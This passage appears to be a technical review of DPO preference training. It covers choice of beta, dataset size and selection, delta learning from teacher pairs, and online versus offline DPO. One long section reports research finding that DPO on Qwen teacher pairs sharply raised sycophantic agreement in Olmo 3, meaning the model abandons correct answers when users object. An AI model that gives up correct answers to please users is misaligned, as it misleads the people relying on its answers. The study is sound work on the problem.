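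The best $\beta$ depends on the model, the loss and the learning rate. Yu and colleagues used 0.05 for their final Gemma-2b model and 0.01 for Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues ran 60 combinations of settings with standard DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, and the ten best all had a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With the length-normalised loss, the best $\beta$ was 25, which raised the average score by 5.5 points at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-7}$, a $\beta$ of 25 raised it by only 3.5 points, while a $\beta$ of 5 raised it by 4.1.

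Yu and colleagues tested sequence length and the reference model on 10,000 random pairs. By default, they limited sequences to 1,024 tokens and used the SFT model as the reference.

| Sequence limit | Reference model | Open LLM Leaderboard | Arena-Hard (modified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 54.67 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | SFT model | 55.13 | 11.6 |
| 2,048 | SFT model | 55.31 | 12.7 |
| 2,048 | SFT model after more SFT on the chosen replies | 55.39 | 13.1 |
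| 2,048 | SFT model after DPO | 55.42 | 12.5 |
| 2,048 | Llama-3-8B | 55.31 | 12.7 |

Doubling the limit raised both scores. Yu and colleagues suggest that multi-turn conversations need the higher limit and that longer replies may contain more complex reasoning. But the gains are small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. Yu and colleagues also removed the padding tokens, which cut the DPO training time for Llama-3-8B from 15.7 to 11.4 hours.

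Changing the reference model made almost no difference, so the SFT model, which needs no extra training, remained the reference. The Llama-3-8B row may contain an error, because its scores on both benchmarks are identical to those in the SFT row, which is unlikely for two different reference models.

### Random pairs against selected pairs

Some researchers argue that a small set of excellent examples can replace a large dataset. Yu and colleagues tested this by choosing 10,000 pairs from their pool of 264,000 in five ways:

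- Longest prefers long replies.
- AlpaGasus keeps replies with the highest quality ratings.
- Deita combines quality with the diversity of the prompts.
- Argilla removes pairs whose two replies have similar scores.
- A2, their own method, removes pairs whose scores differ by less than 2 points out of 10. It then groups the rest by score difference and takes the pairs with the best chosen replies from each group.

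A random sample of 100,000 pairs beat all five selections on both benchmarks, but it was ten times larger, so the result does not show that random choice is better than selection. With 10,000 pairs each, only A2 was competitive with random choice on both benchmarks. This equal-sized comparison gives no sign that the filters helped.

But it is a weak test of selection by quality, because about two thirds of the pool had no quality scores and Yu and colleagues estimated them with a reward model. The model's scores matched the recorded preference in only 68% of pairs. On replies with known scores, its average error was 1.4 points, which is large compared with A2's threshold of 2. Better scores might have led to a better selection.

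These filters select from the full set of 264,000 pairs, so they save training time but not the cost of collecting preferences. A developer who already has the pairs and can train on them all has little reason to discard nine tenths.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared ways of pairing replies to the same prompts. With DPO, randomly chosen pairs raised the average benchmark score by 4.6 points and the original UltraFeedback pairs by 3.6. But the original pairs beat the random ones by 1.2 points with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, so a pair may be more useful for one training method than for another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier selection methods treat quality as a property of the data and ignore the model and the training settings.

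Ettinger and colleagues had more success by choosing the mixture of subjects. They started with 100,000 prompts sampled almost uniformly, which was a strong baseline. They built nine mixtures by hand, and their final mixture beat random sampling. Because they picked it by its results, its measured advantage may be somewhat larger than its true one.

The effects of a mixture were also hard to predict. In experiments that combined 50,000 prompts from the baseline with 50,000 from one subject, adding more coding prompts lowered the coding scores.

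### New prompts and new replies

Extra preference pairs help more when they have new prompts. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues found that DPO results improved as they added pairs with distinct prompts. They also enlarged UltraFeedback by reusing its 64,000 prompts with different replies, but this brought no significant gain. Prompts not seen during SFT did slightly better than prompts reused from SFT.

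Mathematics may be an exception. *PORT* (2024) made rejected replies for GSM8K by changing digits in correct solutions. With three rejected replies per correct solution, accuracy reached 59.3%, compared with about 54.7% for the base model. Extra wrong solutions could show the model more kinds of mistake, but tripling the number of pairs also triples the updates in each pass, which may explain part of the gain.

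A narrow task may need few pairs. *Focused-DPO* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on pairs sampled from the model itself, using a version of DPO that concentrates on the parts of a program where errors are likely.

| Pairs | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 71.4% |
| 2,500 | 84.7% | 71.9% |
| 5,000 | 87.8% | 76.1% |
| 10,000 | 87.8% | 75.6% |

Scores on both coding tests rose clearly up to 5,000 preference pairs, but doubling the number to 10,000 brought no further gain. A general assistant has to learn to handle many more kinds of request, so it may benefit from more pairs.

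### Better replies to the same prompts

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the replies while keeping the prompts and the number of pairs fixed. They started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and used 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They scored several replies to each prompt with a reward model and sorted them into five levels. The table shows the results of improving the chosen reply while always using the worst reply as the rejected one. Each score is an average over three seeds.

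| Chosen reply | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Low | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| High | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Best | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 62.2 |

Improving the chosen replies raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points without adding any pairs. When the chosen reply was always the best one, changing the rejected reply changed the score by only 2.9 points. The gap between the two replies also mattered less than the quality of the chosen reply.

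IFEval and GSM8K scores improved by only about one point between the lowest and highest levels. The larger gain on AlpacaEval 2 may be partly because the reward model and that test's judge favour similar responses. The TruthfulQA scores should also be treated with caution, because some UltraFeedback prompts come from TruthfulQA.

These results are compatible with the failure of the filters in *LIONs*, because Pan and colleagues used better replies to the same prompts, while those filters discarded some of the prompts. A filter that keeps only highly rated replies may favour easy prompts and leave out those the model would learn most from.

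Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to include many good replies. In their analysis, DPO does not directly raise the probability of a good reply that never appears in the comparisons. They assume that each reply's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real model replies share parameters, so training on one can also change the probabilities of others.

### Dataset sizes in recent pipelines

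Recent fully open pipelines use between 200,000 and 260,000 prompts for preference training, usually in a single pass.

| Training | Year | Size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | 200,000 prompts | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 259,922 prompts | 1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline DPO | 2026 | 245,898 pairs | 1 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B and 70B, online DPO | 2026 | 242,688 prompts | 1 |

The similar sizes are not independent evidence that about 250,000 is the best number, because the datasets share prompts. Xu and colleagues took the Apertus prompts from the Olmo 3 Instruct dataset and wrote new replies. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 English, single-turn pairs from the same dataset for its experiments.

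The number of passes varies more between projects. Yu and colleagues made two passes for their final Gemma-2b model and one for Llama-3-8B, after adding three more datasets to their original pool. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes two passes over a combination of two public datasets, UltraFeedback and MagPie.

None of the size comparisons by Yu, Lambert, Ettinger and their colleagues shows how much DPO gains beyond a few hundred thousand pairs. *TUR-DPO* (2026) uses 614,000 pairs covering six kinds of task, but a good result from one large dataset doesn't show how much the last few hundred thousand pairs contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model on nested samples of the data and tuning the number of updates for each.

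Research on reward models covers a similar range, with mixed results. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) studied four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. For most datasets and tasks, adding examples did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Its largest dataset therefore had only 1,000 prompts, far fewer than in the DPO datasets for Olmo 3 and Apertus.

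## What the contrast inside a preference pair teaches

DPO trains a model on the difference between the two replies in a pair. A model can therefore improve by training on replies no better than its own, as long as the rejected replies are clearly worse. It can also pick up any other habit that separates the chosen replies from the rejected ones. In Olmo 3, DPO made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user disputed it, although the training data contained no visible examples of this behaviour.

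### Why DPO learns a difference

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \right]$$

Here $w$ is the pair's weight, between 0 and 1. SFT on the chosen reply would use only the first term in the brackets, while DPO also subtracts the second. If both replies are polite, the two terms largely cancel on politeness, so the pair teaches the model little about it. If only the chosen reply shows its working, the second term doesn't cancel that feature, and the model learns to show its working more often.

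The model that trains on the pairs is called the student, and the models that write the replies are its teachers. Suppose teacher C writes every chosen reply and teacher R writes every rejected one. Given two replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is:

$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b) + p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\!\left( \log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)} \right)$$

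This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Putting that reward into the formula for the best model, from the derivation of DPO, gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO depends only on the ratio of the teachers' probabilities. For example, suppose the student shows its working in 50% of its replies, teacher C in 40% and teacher R in 20%. SFT on teacher C's replies would pull the student down towards 40%. With $\beta = 1$, fully converged DPO would multiply the student's odds of showing its working by 2.67, raising its rate to 73%, above both teachers. A smaller $\beta$ would raise it further, although developers normally stop training long before convergence.

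### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even when SFT on the chosen reply would harm it or have no effect. The pair needs only a useful difference in quality between the two replies, which they call the delta.

The first test of this used a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a reply. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per reply.

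| Training | Headings in chosen reply | Headings in rejected reply | Headings per reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Every training reply had fewer headings than the model normally wrote, so SFT reduced the number. In the DPO pairs, the chosen reply had three headings and the rejected reply had two. Training on these pairs raised the number to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs showed that more headings were better, but did not show how many were enough.

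The next experiment used general quality as the contrast. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the chosen replies to 50,000 prompts, and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. Before further training, the 8B model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. DPO on the pairs raised its average to 64.3, while SFT on its own replies lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points could be noise, but the order of the results fits the hypothesis.

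Geng and colleagues then applied the method to the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. Lambert and colleagues had built the official Tülu 3 pairs using replies from much larger models, which GPT-4o judged at an estimated cost of $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but used replies from small models. Instead of using a judge, they always marked the reply from the larger model in each pair as chosen.

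| Preference pairs | Chosen-reply teacher's average | Student's average | Teacher's GSM8K score | Student's GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Official Tülu 3 pairs | Several models | 63.0 | Several models | 84.2 |

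The best of the cheap datasets matched the official one on the average of eleven benchmarks, but the model that wrote its chosen replies, Qwen 2.5 3B, was much stronger than the student on MATH, scoring 63.1 to the student's 31.2. The GSM8K result with Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the teacher is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student improved by 3.8 points even though this teacher scored about 10 points below it.

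### How large the difference should be

To measure the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5. The student's average performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen replies also brought little further gain once they were as good as the student's own.

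Training on two datasets made the student worse. The 72B model wrote the chosen replies, and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected replies fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected replies were much better than the student's own.

Pan and colleagues used the same student model and found that the quality of the chosen reply mattered more than the gap between the chosen and rejected replies. Their largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, a single chat test that has little weight in an average of eleven benchmarks, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

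Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Here each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between that vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. Training a student to prefer teacher C's labels to teacher R's moves it, on average, in the direction $v$:

$$v = \frac{\theta_C}{\lVert\theta_C\rVert} - \frac{\theta_R}{\lVert\theta_R\rVert}, \qquad \langle v, \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_C - \alpha_R$$

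If teacher C is 70% accurate and teacher R is 60% accurate, their cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so $v$ has a component of 0.28 towards the truth. It also contains the teachers' errors, which harm the student if they reinforce its own. In a space with many dimensions, randomly drawn errors rarely point in the same direction. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve a student that is already 80% accurate. Language models train on much of the same web text and may share errors, so the proof is less reassuring for them.

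### Preference data in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The usual method needs replies from many models, and few open models produced written reasoning. To test the value of the contrast, they also gave a development version of the 7B model more SFT on the same chosen replies.

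| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on chosen replies | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT on the chosen replies lowered all ten scores. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these replies were weaker than the examples from the earlier SFT stage. DPO raised the average by 2.6 points, although IFEval fell by 4.5. DPO could therefore improve the average score using replies that no longer helped as SFT examples. The experiment does not test whether a student can overtake its teachers, because Qwen3-32B was stronger than the SFT model on every benchmark.

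Training on the same pairs does not always help. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. DPO on Olmo 3's Think pairs at first made the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. The drop appeared to come from the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the sub-networks, because its settings were meant for higher learning rates. With the mechanism on, DPO changed the top-ranked sub-network for 54% of tokens. Switching it off cut this to 5%, and DPO then improved the quality of replies while preserving reasoning.

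For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues combined the Qwen pairs with pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. At first, using a better judge and stronger models to write the replies brought no improvement over the older Olmo 2 data, probably because both replies in a pair were now good.

| Preference pairs | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Updated GPT-judged pairs | 55.4 |
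| With replies from weak models added | 56.3 |
| With the worst reply always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen pairs only | 57.6 |
| Qwen and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

Making the rejected replies worse raised the average by two points. The combined data did best, but about two thirds of its lead over the Qwen pairs alone came from one set of reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard.

The Qwen replies also differed in ways that Ettinger and colleagues did not want the model to learn. In a fifth of these pairs, the chosen reply was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so the researchers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. Developers can control length because they can measure it in each pair, but many other differences between two models are harder to see.

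### The MaxMin rule

Developers can also create a large contrast by collecting replies from many models. Under the MaxMin rule, a judge scores every reply to a prompt, and the highest-scored and lowest-scored replies form the pair. Xu and colleagues used this rule for Apertus 1.5. In the offline data, chosen replies averaged 4.90 and rejected replies averaged 1.13.

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, which shares several contributors with the Apertus project, compared MaxMin with other rules for choosing pairs. It applied each rule to replies from 30 open-weight models to the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO on each resulting set of pairs. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

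| Rule | Replies judged per prompt | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 |

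Double Thompson sampling looks for the best replies, so it often paired two good answers and did worse than choosing pairs at random. MaxMin did far better on average, but its whole lead over random pairs came from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. It was no better than random pairs on GSM8K and 4.4 points worse on IFEval.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* recommends its own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, over MaxMin. Both use a reward model to predict which two replies differ most in quality, so the judge has to score only those two. The Qwen pairs had the highest average with DPO but did much worse with IPO and SimPO. They were also worse than random pairs for training a reward model. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair.

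### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies an unwanted result of this contrast, sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disputes it.

The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 models had answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate is the percentage of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

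| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct after SFT | 12.5% |
| After official DPO | 31.6% |
| After official RLVR | 33.0% |
| SFT model + DPO on Qwen pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT model + DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT model + more SFT on all chosen replies | 21.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% |
| After official DPO | 7.0% |
| SFT model + DPO on Qwen replies to Tülu 3 prompts | 27.0% |
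| SFT model + DPO on Olmo 3 data | 28.6% |

The sycophancy rate more than doubled at Olmo 3's DPO stage, and the Qwen pairs had the larger effect. The official Tülu 3 model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but when Blank and colleagues kept its prompts and replaced the replies with Qwen pairs, its rate also more than doubled. The prompts and the algorithm alone therefore cannot explain the rise.

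SFT on Olmo 3's chosen replies caused less than half the increase that DPO did. Six other methods that learn from a contrast, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, produced rates between 32% and 45%. The 45% figure is uncertain because that model gave no readable answer in almost half of its second turns.

### How the teachers predict the student

Blank and colleagues trained 15 more student models on replies from different pairs of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 teachers. For each pair of teachers, they divided the sycophancy rate of the one that wrote the chosen replies by the rate of the other, took the natural logarithm and compared the result with the student's own rate. They chose this measure because DPO's reward depends on the log-ratio of the teachers' probabilities. The measure accounted for about three quarters of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the results.

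| Chosen-reply teacher (rate) | Rejected-reply teacher (rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
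| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

Qwen3-14B was less sycophantic than the SFT student, but using its replies as the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones raised the student's sycophancy rate to 36.5%. As in the experiment with bold headings, the student exceeded both teachers. Llama 3.1 8B was far more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B, but using its replies as the chosen ones had little effect when the rejected replies came from a similarly sycophantic model.

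The log-ratio does not explain every result. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, so training the student to prefer its replies over Qwen3-4B's should have lowered the student's rate of sycophancy, but the rate roughly doubled. Larger teachers may differ from smaller ones in other ways that also make students give in. Size alone does not explain the results either, because with the two Olmo 2 teachers the student became more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen replies.

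Swapping the labels on the original Qwen pairs cut the rate to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues give the rate with the original labels as 35% in the text and 38.1% in their detailed results. The swap is not a practical remedy, since the swapped model's accuracy on the full MMLU was 39%, compared with 58% for the original, partly because it often reached the length limit before answering.

The test is also narrow. The questions were fairly easy, the students had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the second answer had to be a single letter, which left no room to defend the first one. DPO did not make both models more agreeable in every situation. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and DPO barely changed that. For Tülu 3, DPO on Qwen pairs lowered the rate from 71% to 60%.

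### Why filtering largely failed

Blank and colleagues looked for examples of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and 11 of these involved a factual correction by the user. None of the 11 showed the assistant giving up a correct answer. The researchers also used a language model to find pairs in which exactly one reply endorsed a user's false belief. That was the chosen reply in only 10.6% of these pairs, so the visible content of the data favoured correcting the user.

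They then measured the difference between the two replies in each pair, using the model's internal activations, and ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the change DPO had caused on the sycophancy test. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs had little effect. In earlier work, filtering out 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

Another method selected the 25,000 Qwen pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on them produced a sycophancy rate less than 3 points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs, and removing them from the dataset did not lower the rate.

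The effect is spread widely across the Qwen pairs. Training on a random sample of 10,000 pairs gave a rate of 14.3%, 50,000 gave 27.3%, and 75,000 gave 31.1%, about the same as the official DPO model. Filtering out a few tens of thousands of pairs would leave more than enough to produce the behaviour.

The formula for DPO's optimal model explains why students learn a ratio, but it covers only replies to the training prompts. Experiments show that the effect also transfers to disputes with users, which hardly appear in those prompts. This is probably because the same parameters produce replies in both situations, so many small changes to replies in one can alter replies in the other.

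### Choosing the models that write the pairs

The choice of teachers therefore affects the student's behaviour, even if every reply looks harmless. Developers usually choose teachers for a large gap in ability, but DPO can transfer other differences between them too. Inspecting individual replies may not reveal these differences, so developers can test the teachers before generating any data, though they have to know which behaviours to test for.

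Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar sycophancy rates, and suggest that developers can approximate this by having a judge choose from a large pool of models. The evidence for such pools is mixed. Tülu 3's judged pairs lowered the sycophancy rate slightly, but Olmo 3's raised it from 12.5% to 21.1%. The Tülu 3 data does not record which model wrote each reply, so Blank and colleagues could not check whether its teachers' rates explain the fall.

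They did not test the MaxMin rule. It draws on a large pool of models, but if the same strong models usually score highest and the same weak ones lowest, the pairs will still contain a consistent difference between two groups of teachers. Developers could check this by counting how often each model wrote the chosen and rejected replies, then weighting each model's sycophancy rate by those counts.

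## Offline, on-policy and online preference learning

Other models wrote most of the preference data described so far. Developers can instead sample replies from the model being trained and have a judge rank them. The preference pairs then no longer contain consistent differences between two teacher models, but sampling and judging take compute, and the model learns whatever the judge prefers.

In controlled experiments on small models, training on newly generated replies tends to work better than training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Results from full training pipelines are more mixed. For Apertus 1.5, online DPO alone was enough for the 8B model, but it made the 70B model's replies short and brittle unless offline DPO came first.

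### Three schedules called "online"

Papers use "online" for three different schedules:

- In a single round, the model writes all its replies before training starts. The data is on-policy at first, but the training is offline because the pairs never change. Yu and colleagues call the last stage of their pipeline online, but it follows this schedule.
- In iterative training, the model writes replies to some of the prompts and trains on them. The updated model then writes replies to the next group of prompts.
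- In fully online training, the model writes new replies for every update.

The schedules differ in how old the replies are when the model learns from them. The table shows this for 60,000 prompts, with one pair per prompt and 128 pairs per update.

| Schedule | Times the model writes replies | Age of the oldest replies, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1 | 468 |
| Three iterations | 3 | 156 |
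| Fully online | 469 | 0 |

### One step of online DPO

Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 8B with the fully online schedule. Each update had four steps:

1. The current model wrote 12 replies to each of 256 prompts.
2. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored the helpfulness of every reply from 1 to 5.
3. The highest-scored and lowest-scored replies to each prompt formed a pair, as in the MaxMin rule.
4. The DPO loss on the 256 pairs determined the update, and the updated model wrote the next batch of replies.

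For the egg question, nine of the 12 replies might reach the correct answer, 42, and three might contain a mistake. The chosen reply would probably be clear and correct, and the rejected reply wrong. If all 12 were correct, the model could learn only a difference in explanation or style from the pair.

Offline and online DPO use the same loss for each pair, $\ell_\theta$, but average it over different pairs:

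$$L_{\text{offline}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_c,y_r)\big], \qquad L_{\text{online}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\;(y_c,y_r)\sim J(\pi_\theta)}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed dataset and $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the set of pairs the judge forms from the current model's replies. Online training takes only the prompts from the dataset.

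One pass over 242,688 prompts took 948 updates and generated about 2.9 million replies, of which only one in six was used in a preference pair. The run used 24 machines, eight of them for the judge, and finished in under 12 hours. The 70B model needed 144 machines, even with eight replies per prompt instead of 12.

### The argument for fresh replies

The case for online data rests on three premises. The first is that training changes what the model writes, so a fixed set of preference pairs ends up covering replies the model no longer gives and contains less and less information about its current mistakes.

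The second premise is that DPO can raise the probability of replies that appear in no pair. The loss can fall even when both replies in a pair become less probable, and since all probabilities must add up to one, other replies then gain what these two lose. The table shows this for the earlier example of a threefold shift in which both replies lose probability:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after |
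|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Rejected | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| All others | 0.940 | 0.983 |

The loss function does not control which other replies gain the 0.043 of probability that the pair lost, so some of it could go to replies worse than either one in the pair.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed the first part of this process in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The chosen replies in their datasets became less probable during training, most clearly in the offline runs. They note that the size of the drop depends on the dataset.

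The third premise is that fresh samples correct such shifts. If a bad reply becomes more likely, the model will soon produce it, the judge can reject it, and the next update will make it less likely. This works only if the judge rates the new reply as bad. Tang and colleagues found that their judge became less accurate as the model moved away from the judge's training data.

### Why coverage is not enough

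Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training using the same loss (IPO) and the same original preference data. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter model, whose preferences they treated as the true ones. The offline runs trained directly on these labels. The online runs used a smaller preference model, trained on the same labels, to judge newly generated replies.

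Both the offline and online runs improved at first, then got worse as the model moved further from its starting point. At the same distance, the online runs generally did better, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so better tuning of the online runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

They then saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. When the pairs were shuffled, most of the gap between offline and online training remained on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled pairs came close to the online result.

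Shuffling does not change which replies the data covers, so coverage alone cannot explain the online advantage. The result fits the third premise better, because a correction helps most when the model is making the mistake. But light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that replies can be a few updates old.

Offline training still fell short of online training when the final online models wrote both replies in every pair, and it improved the starting model only slightly. Geng and colleagues saw a similar problem when both replies were far better than those of the model being trained. Replies close to what the starting model would write worked better, which supports the single-round schedule as a substitute for online training that uses less compute.

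The offline models became better at telling chosen from rejected replies, reaching 60 to 70% accuracy on the original pairs. The online models stayed below 50% accuracy but wrote better replies. DPO's training objective is therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes. Yu and colleagues' results on held-out pairs also suggested this.

Most runs in these experiments used models with 770 million parameters, and the model that supplied the true preferences also scored the results. The gap persisted in larger models, but the researchers did not test the strongest models of the time.

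### Where the best replies lie

Fresh samples help more on some tasks than on others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested how the value of these samples depends on the starting model. They used simple rewards based on reply length, so they knew which replies were best.

| Task | Best replies | Effect of fresher samples |
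|---|---|---|
| Shortest reply | Rare under the starting model | Faster learning and higher reward |
| Average length (203 tokens) | Common under the starting model | Almost none |
| Shortest reply, with mostly truncated replies in the preference data | Rare under the starting model | Large gains in learning speed |

The main experiments used PPO with a fixed update size and varied how many replies the model wrote at a time. When it wrote more at once, later updates used older samples. Fresher samples also helped two other methods that learn from rewards, in tests with more realistic preference data and a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

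Repeated rounds of sampling and training can lead a model to replies it rarely writes, if it can get there gradually. A model that usually writes 200 tokens may almost never write 20, but some of its replies will be shorter than others, and training on those makes the next batch shorter. This may not work for a missing fact, because if none of the model's replies contains the fact, the judge can't pick one that does.

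Tajwar and colleagues expect many chat tasks to resemble the first case, because people tend to prefer longer replies than the starting model writes. But this preference may be partly a bias, so learning to satisfy it faster does not always make a better assistant. In real tasks, developers also rarely know in advance where the best replies lie.

The algorithm also affects how old samples can be before training suffers. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch of replies as with one, because it ignores replies whose probability has changed too much. A method that trained only on the best of several replies improved with a second update but got worse with many more.

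### The puzzle of learning from the same pairs

Online training can beat offline training even when the reward model has learned from the same preference pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is surprising, because a reward model can lose information from the pairs, and neither it nor samples from the model being trained can add any.

The best supported of the explanations tested was a gap between generation and verification, meaning that good replies are harder to write than to recognise. The preference pairs may be enough to train a simple judge of replies, even if they are not enough to train a model to write good ones directly. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among models that do well under such a judge.

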